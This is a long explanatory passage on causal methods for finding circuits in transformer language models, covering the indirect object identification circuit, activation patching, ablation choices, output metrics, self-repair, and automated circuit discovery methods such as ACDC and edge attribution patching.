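# Causal methods for finding circuits in neural networks, and how robust their findings are

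## What is a circuit, and why look for it by intervention?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets rather than a programmer. Knowing how they trained a network tells its developers little about how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find this out by studying the computation inside the network. One of the main things it studies is the circuit, a small part of a trained network that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. To find a circuit, researchers usually change some of the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) and observe what happens to the output.

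### From a prompt to scores for the next token

Most circuit research on language concerns the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to that token coming next.

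*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps from tokens to logits in a way that suits the search for circuits. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Each later component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result. No component can overwrite the stream, though one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum at the last position into logits.

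Each layer has several attention heads, which work side by side, and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. At position i, a head computes a query from the residual stream there and compares it with a key computed at each position up to i. The comparison yields weights A(i, j), which are positive and sum to one; a head "attends" to the positions where its weights are large. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

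W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. Where a head looks and what it copies from there are thus separate matters, which researchers can study separately.

An MLP block processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's components at one position, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream at that position.

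### The network as a graph

Since the stream is a sum, the input to any head is the tokens' starting vectors plus the output of each component in earlier layers. We can therefore draw the network as a computation graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made up of the nodes and edges that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made that claim testable in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Let M be the full network and C the circuit. C(x) is the output on the prompt x when the experimenter switches off every node outside C. If C(x) stays close to M(x), the full network's output, over many prompts, the circuit suffices for the behaviour, at least under that way of switching nodes off. The definition leaves open whether a node is a whole head,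 a single neuron, or a direction in activation space that no single neuron represents.

### Why reading the activations is not enough

Observing a network is easier than intervening on it. The usual tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as the tense of the main verb, from the network's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of such studies between 2016 and 2019. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it.

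Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information in a network that does not help with the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. A probe still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

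*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the information it encodes. The researchers removed a piece of information and measured how much BERT's word prediction worsened. To remove it, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions the probe relied on from BERT's final activations, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Before the removal, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation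 with the drop in word prediction accuracy. The result covers only BERT's final activations, and the researchers suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Interventions can also mislead. To erase grammatical dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions deleted. Without this random control, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the labels are important.

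Even with newer tools, being able to read information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model's activations. The paper broke the probe's direction into smaller learned directions and switched off selected ones. The directions closest to the probe's were often not the ones that affected the model's answers. Switching off directions chosen for both their closeness and how active they were changed the answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by closeness alone.

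### Where the method and the programme came from

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) set out the logic of these interventions for medicine and policy before they were used on language models. A drug might act on a disease but also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin might affect the disease too. The drug would then have a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in the patient's condition must then come through the aspirin. But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

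In a neural network, researchers can intervene directly on the components that might carry an effect from input to output. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as these mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the prompt about the nurse but set that neuron to the value it takes on the prompt about the man. Relatively few components carried much of the effect. This is encouraging for the search for circuits small enough to understand, though the result concerns only gender bias in sentences written to elicit it.

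The circuits programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, largely by reading its weights. They found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and could see in the weights how the network builds them from simpler curve detectors. In another circuit, two mirrored pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and then feed neurons that respond to both. They drew three claims from such cases, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third. They also found neurons that did not fit these claims well, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars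 and cat legs. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language, but only in toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. It was still unclear whether anyone could find a circuit in a language model that hadn't been simplified for the purpose.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

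Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They chose a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. If the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. IOI has remained a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the results can be compared with earlier findings.

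The measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts generated from 15 sentence templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal each head sends directly to the logits with the signal it sends when the prompt contains three unrelated names, and noted which replacements lowered the logit difference most. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those heads, and continued back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

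| Class | Heads | Layers (counted from 0) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | Detect that a name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | 9, 10 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
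| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9–11 | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

In the example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John". Induction heads at the same position attend to "went", the token after the first "John", where a previous token head has stored information about the name. Both groups write a signal about the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy that signal into the stream at "to", where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

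The signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated them with prompts in which one part was right and the other wrong, and found that position had more than twice the effect. The negative name movers are harder to explain, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside the circuit by fixing each one's output at its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference was then 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour with 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The MLP blocks stayed on throughout, though, and removing those after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model can no longer do the task. The circuit therefore explains how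 attention heads route the names while the MLPs are running. Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

### Where such a finding can give way

Someone who repeated this work with other choices, most obviously other prompts, might find a different circuit. All 15 templates have the same basic form, with two names, one of them repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. These results support the circuit, because they are what one would expect if the model relies on detecting duplicates. But on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account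 does not cover. A circuit that is right for the prompts used to find it may therefore be incomplete for other prompts that pose the same problem.

Researchers must make choices when they search for a circuit. Replacing activations with values from prompts with three unrelated names removes some information and preserves the rest, and a different replacement would remove different information. Researchers must also decide how large an effect a head needs to have to be included in the circuit. Wang and colleagues set this threshold at 2% for the backup heads and described the choice as arbitrary. If such choices change which heads are included, the result partly reflects the procedure, not just the network.

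A circuit also depends on the units used to describe it. A graph of heads cannot show that one head does two jobs, or that several heads share one. Neurons or learned features divide the same computation differently, so two faithful graphs in different units may give different explanations of how the model finds "Mary". Unlike heads and neurons, learned features come from a second network, which is trained to break activations into a dictionary of directions. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds, the random starting points of training, as a known problem with such dictionaries. A circuit built from learned features can therefore change even when the language model and the prompts stay the same.

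Finally, the network under study comes from a single training run. Another run from different starting weights, or further training of the same model, might produce a network that solves the task with different heads or by a different procedure. Olah and colleagues noted that if circuits do not recur across networks, researchers will have to pick a few important models to study and hope that these stop changing. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues also found a small set of heads that acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

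## How does swapping an activation measure what a component does?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by repeated activation patching, which means running the network on one prompt while giving a component the activation it had on another. This produces a score for each component. The score's meaning depends on which prompt supplies the activation, which run receives it and how the experimenter measures the output.

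### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the same network, which go as follows on the IOI task.

1. Clean run. The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the experimenter saves the output of every head.
2. Corrupted run. The second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The experimenter records the logits.
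3. Patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one head with its saved clean value. All later components compute as usual from the altered residual stream.

Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one, h(x) for the head's activation on the clean prompt and m for the score. The effect of the patch is

IE = m(x′ | do(h = h(x))) − m(x′)

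where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by force. This is Pearl's indirect effect, with the head in the place of the aspirin.

To compare results across prompts and models, researchers divide the patch's effect on the score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after restoring one head. The patch raises the score by 2 − (−4) = 6, out of a gap of 4 − (−4) = 8, so restoring the head recovers 75% of the behaviour. A head that pushes the model away from the right answer gets a negative percentage. The percentages for different heads need not add up to 100, because a late head that takes input from an early one carries some of the same information.

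A full scan repeats the third run for every component. Scanning the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. Scanning the edges between components takes far more, so the automatic methods in the next section often estimate the effects from gradients.

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate the components that deal with the person, but not those that would respond in the same way to any political leader. The way a prompt is corrupted also affects which components are found. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John" in IOI prompts, they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the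 two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They explain that the first corruption traces which name is the answer or where it stands, while changing the names in fixed positions shows where the model processes the names themselves.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The patched run above inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse, inserting a corrupted value into a clean run, noising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

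Two small imaginary circuits show how much the answers can differ. In each, a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B. In the AND circuit, C needs both to produce the right output, and in the OR circuit, either is enough.

| Circuit | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
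| C = A OR B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

The same holds for B. An experimenter who only restores activations would therefore wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the AND circuit, and one who only corrupts them would make the same mistake about the OR circuit.

The order of components in the network also matters. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, even though the model needs the head, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects the information the head copied. A successful restoration therefore identifies one cross-section of a circuit, and everything upstream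 of it can stay corrupted.

Recent work has found the same gap outside these toy gates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on two generally unrelated quantities, neither of which bounds the other. This happens because components can be redundant. If several each carry enough signal to flip the answer, patching in any one of them flips it, however many others there are. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found, in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, that ablating one head did the most harm at a different layer from the one where restoring it helped most.

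### Total effects, direct effects and single paths

When an experimenter changes a head's output, the change can reach the logits in two ways. The head's own addition to the residual stream is different, and later components that read the stream also respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these with two definitions. The total effect of changing a component from z to z′ is the change in the output when all the consequences spread through the network. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original value. (Patching measures the indirect effect of the prompt through a head, which is also the total effect of the head on the output. Both names are in use for the same number.)

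The direct effect is easy to compute, because the stream is a sum. Just before the last matrix, the transformer divides the stream by a measure of its size, σ, a step called normalisation. If σ is held fixed, the direct effect on one token's logit is

DE = w · (a′ − a) / σ

where a and a′ are the component's old and new outputs and w is the direction in the stream that raises that token's logit. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect. Anything earlier in the text must first pass through an attention head.

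Path patching measures the effect of an edge between any two components, just as the direct effect does for an edge to the output. To test the edge from A to B, the experimenter changes A's contribution to B's input only, leaves A's original output in place for all other components, and measures how B's altered output affects the score. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching could not replace it, because patching A and B as whole components can give identical results for two different circuits. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A writes to the output itself, while B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching distinguishes them because the edge from A to the output carries an effect only in the second circuit.

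### What to put in a component's place

In ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with something uninformative and measures how much worse the model does. This needs no specially matched prompt, but the replacement is hard to choose. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. If a head's output is always large, later components have never received a zero from it.

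Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes what the component had computed about this input, which is the loss the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later components, by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by putting it in a state that never arose in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant

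a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

that is, the fixed value a for which the ablated model's predictions M(x; a) stay closest, on average over the task's prompts, to the full model's predictions M(x), with L measuring the distance. It follows from the definition that no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage. Any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing.

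Li and Janson measured this for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table's third column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method, for the median component. The fourth shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Ablation | Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
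|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | Value on another prompt drawn at random | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | Value on a prompt with the names changed | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant a* | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the apparent damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The replacement value also affects how components rank, so experimenters who keep the top twenty heads may keep different heads depending on which value they use.

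Optimal ablation has drawbacks. There is no formula for a*, so the experimenter must search for it separately for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Also, because a* is fitted to one task, it can preserve whatever the component contributes equally on all the task's prompts. A head that always raises the logits of names in general might look unimportant on IOI for this reason.

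The choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion. *Beyond Importance* (2026) used zero ablation to sort groups of components by whether they carry content specific to the prompt, then repeated the analysis with mean ablation. The same first-layer MLP block ranked highest both times, and the two groups of most interest kept their classification, although the effect sizes differed.

An experimenter can also corrupt a run without writing a second prompt, by adding Gaussian noise (large random numbers) to the vectors of the key tokens. The experimenter then restores clean activations as before. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to replacing the tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, restoring the MLP blocks of several adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, a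 pattern that earlier work had taken to show where the model recalls facts. With swapped tokens, the peak was hardly visible. The peak under noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

On IOI, swapping tokens and adding noise led to different sets of important heads under every metric Zhang and Nanda tried. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the tokens only reversed the roles of the two names, but under noise the heads split their attention between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under swapping and about half of it under noise. Noise also made one duplicate token head that is known to help with the task appear to harm it.

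Patching from real prompts reduces this problem but does not remove it. The model does produce each patched activation, but may never naturally produce it in combination with the rest of the run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a network outside its natural range of states. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that play no part in normal operation, and the result may then seem to confirm a false hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting such cases. The benchmark adds pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on its ordinary prompts, so experimenters know that an intervention is misleading if it works through one of them. The paper also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain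 interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations.

### What to measure at the output

The score so far has been the logit difference, but earlier studies have also used the probability of the right answer, and others compare the whole output distribution. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. After they swapped the names in IOI prompts, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so patching a head that opposed the answer could lower it by no more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant about −0.027, and one of the two negative name movers went undetected at −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to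 0.0005 and both negative heads went undetected. Both were still detected with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

Probability also exaggerates some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. A component's contribution to a logit is more stable across settings, because components add vectors to the residual stream and logits depend almost linearly on that sum. Accuracy is even cruder than probability, because it changes only when a component tips the answer over the threshold and so misses the contributions of the others that brought it close.

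The logit difference has its own weakness, which is that it can make damage to the model look like recovery. In the example above, the corrupted run scored −4. If a patch damages the model so badly that "Mary" and "John" end up with equal logits, the difference rises to 0, which the formula counts as recovering 50% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of both answers separately.

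A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens t in the vocabulary with those of the clean run:

KL = Σ_t P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P(t) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows with any departure from the clean one, whether or not the change favors the right answer. This prevents a circuit from scoring well merely because the experimenter left out the negative heads. But KL divergence also measures changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between two verbs that were never plausible answers. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components and consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since the runs take most of the compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

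### When other components compensate

Even with a good replacement and a good metric, ablating a component that the model uses may change nothing, because other components can compensate. This happens in the IOI circuit. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because the eight backup name movers made up most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is a real example of the OR circuit described above, where single ablations make both branches look unimportant.

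McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they named the hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablating a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the favoured token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training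 technique that switches off random parts of the network. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies self-repair after ablating single heads rather than whole layers, and on ordinary text from the training data rather than selected prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied widely across tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

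Part of this repair comes from normalisation, without any backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller σ and amplifies everything that remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect. Zeroing the output of one last-layer head in a small model sometimes raised the logit of the right token, even though the head had been supporting that token.

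How much a model compensates also appears to depend on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, which share the same training data. They split the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost by ablating the heads, and H is the resulting fall in the logit difference at the output. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted and therefore subtract less when the promotion weakens. B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation. For a loss D of 0.5 logits, the logit difference ended 0.05 above its original value in the model with 410 million parameters, but 0.38 below it in the model with 12 billion. Much of this gap came from R, because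 the small model had about 1.1 logits of suppression that could be released and the large one had only 0.2.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether these responses caused the repair by ablating the retrieval heads while holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their original outputs. In the smallest model, the harm rose from −0.07 to 0.73 logits, close to the full loss of 0.80. In the largest model, blocking the backup heads alone added 0.30 logits of harm, even though the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07. A small net response can result from larger changes that cancel out. On this evidence, single ablations should understate a head's importance less in large models than in small ones, but the experiments used only IOI prompts built from templates.

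It remains unclear why networks compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. The compensation may be part of their normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written, even without ablation. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore shrink the correction too, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

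A completely dormant backup is particularly hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved that its activations, its gradients and the effect of ablating it can all be identical to those of a component the model never uses, as long as the main components are intact. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. On the IOI circuit, this ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the experimenter must already know the main components before looking for their backups.

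## How are whole circuits found automatically?

Measuring one edge exactly takes one run of the network per prompt, and a transformer has far more edges than heads. Researchers usually give each head three inputs, for its query, key and value, because an earlier component can affect which positions a head attends to without affecting what it copies from them. In GPT-2 small, each input of a head in layer l (counted from 0) reads from the token embeddings and from the 12 heads and one MLP block of every earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13l sources. Over all layers, heads and inputs, this comes to 31,320 edges. The inputs of the MLP blocks add 1,014 and those of the logits 157, for a total of 32,491, the number given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Testing each edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. For larger models, *Query Circuits*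 (2025) counts 1.6 million edges in Llama-3-8B and 2.2 million in GPT-2 XL, which has fewer parameters than Llama-3-8B but more layers.

### Cutting one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine shared by people who find circuits by hand. They choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then choose the units of the graph and patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching. It takes a graph G, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.

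1. Start with H, a copy of the full graph, and sort its nodes so that the output comes first.
2. At the next node v, take one of the edges that enter it, say from w. Cut the edge by replacing w's contribution to v's input with the value it has on the corrupted prompt.
3. Compute how much the cut increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of H. If the increase is below τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
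4. Repeat for the other edges into v, then move to the next node, until the search reaches the input.

ACDC tests each edge with all previously cut edges still removed, so the order of the search can determine which redundant components it keeps. In the OR circuit of the previous section, either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour. If ACDC cuts A first, nothing changes, so it discards A. Cutting B then breaks the behaviour, so it keeps B. Had the search started with B, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting, and it affected the results on one of their tasks.

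ACDC's best-known result is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. The type of ablation also mattered. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the exact circuit at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts.

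ACDC still needs a run for each edge it tests. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up the search by using lower numerical precision for part of the computation, says ACDC requires too much compute for anything larger than GPT-2 small. That limit depends on how much compute is available, since Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

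### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let z_u be the output of component u on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. A later component v reads a sum that contains z_u, so patching the edge from u to v adds z′_u − z_u to v's input and changes nothing else there. If L is the loss (for example, the logit difference with its sign reversed), a first-order Taylor expansion gives

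L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input in the clean run. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply all the activations, and a single backward pass supplies all the gradients. The experimenter can then score every edge with a multiplication. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that these estimates recovered the edges of known circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over their tasks.

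The estimate assumes that the loss changes at the same rate all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Suppose that the loss L depends on a single activation m as L(m) = min(m, 1), with m = 3 on the clean prompt and m = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But L is flat at m = 3, so its gradient there is 0, and EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) · 0 = 0, the same as an edge with no effect.

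Edge attribution patching (EAP) cannot use KL divergence as its loss. KL divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues solved both problems with EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

score(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/K) Σ_{k=1..K} ∇_v L( e′ + (k/K)(e − e′) )

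e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and K is the number of steps. In the example, the gradient of min(m, 1) is 1 while m is below 1 and 0 above it. Its average between 0 and 3 is 1/3, so the score is (0 − 3) · 1/3 = −1, which is the true effect. With a finite K, the score is approximate. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which puts the sample points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the score is −0.6. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* starts the sum at the corrupted prompt, which would include two points with a gradient of 1 and give −1.2.

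In a real network, even infinitely many steps may not give the exact effect of a patch. Blending the embeddings changes all the components at once and along curved paths, whereas patching changes one edge while the rest of the prompt stays clean. A variant called EAP-IG-activations blends the activations instead, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges failed because many of the chosen heads had no input from within the circuit. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. Its scores correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on all six tasks, always higher than EAP's. Its total error was not consistently smaller, so its advantage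 seems to come from ranking the few most important edges correctly. On IOI, neither method did well with the logit difference as the metric. Their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's behaviour, while circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 80%.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. It passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. In practice, this means treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass:

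- in normalisation, the size σ by which the network divides the residual stream;
- in an attention head, the attention weights;
- in a neuron that computes x · Φ(x), the factor Φ(x), where Φ is a curve rising from 0 to 1.

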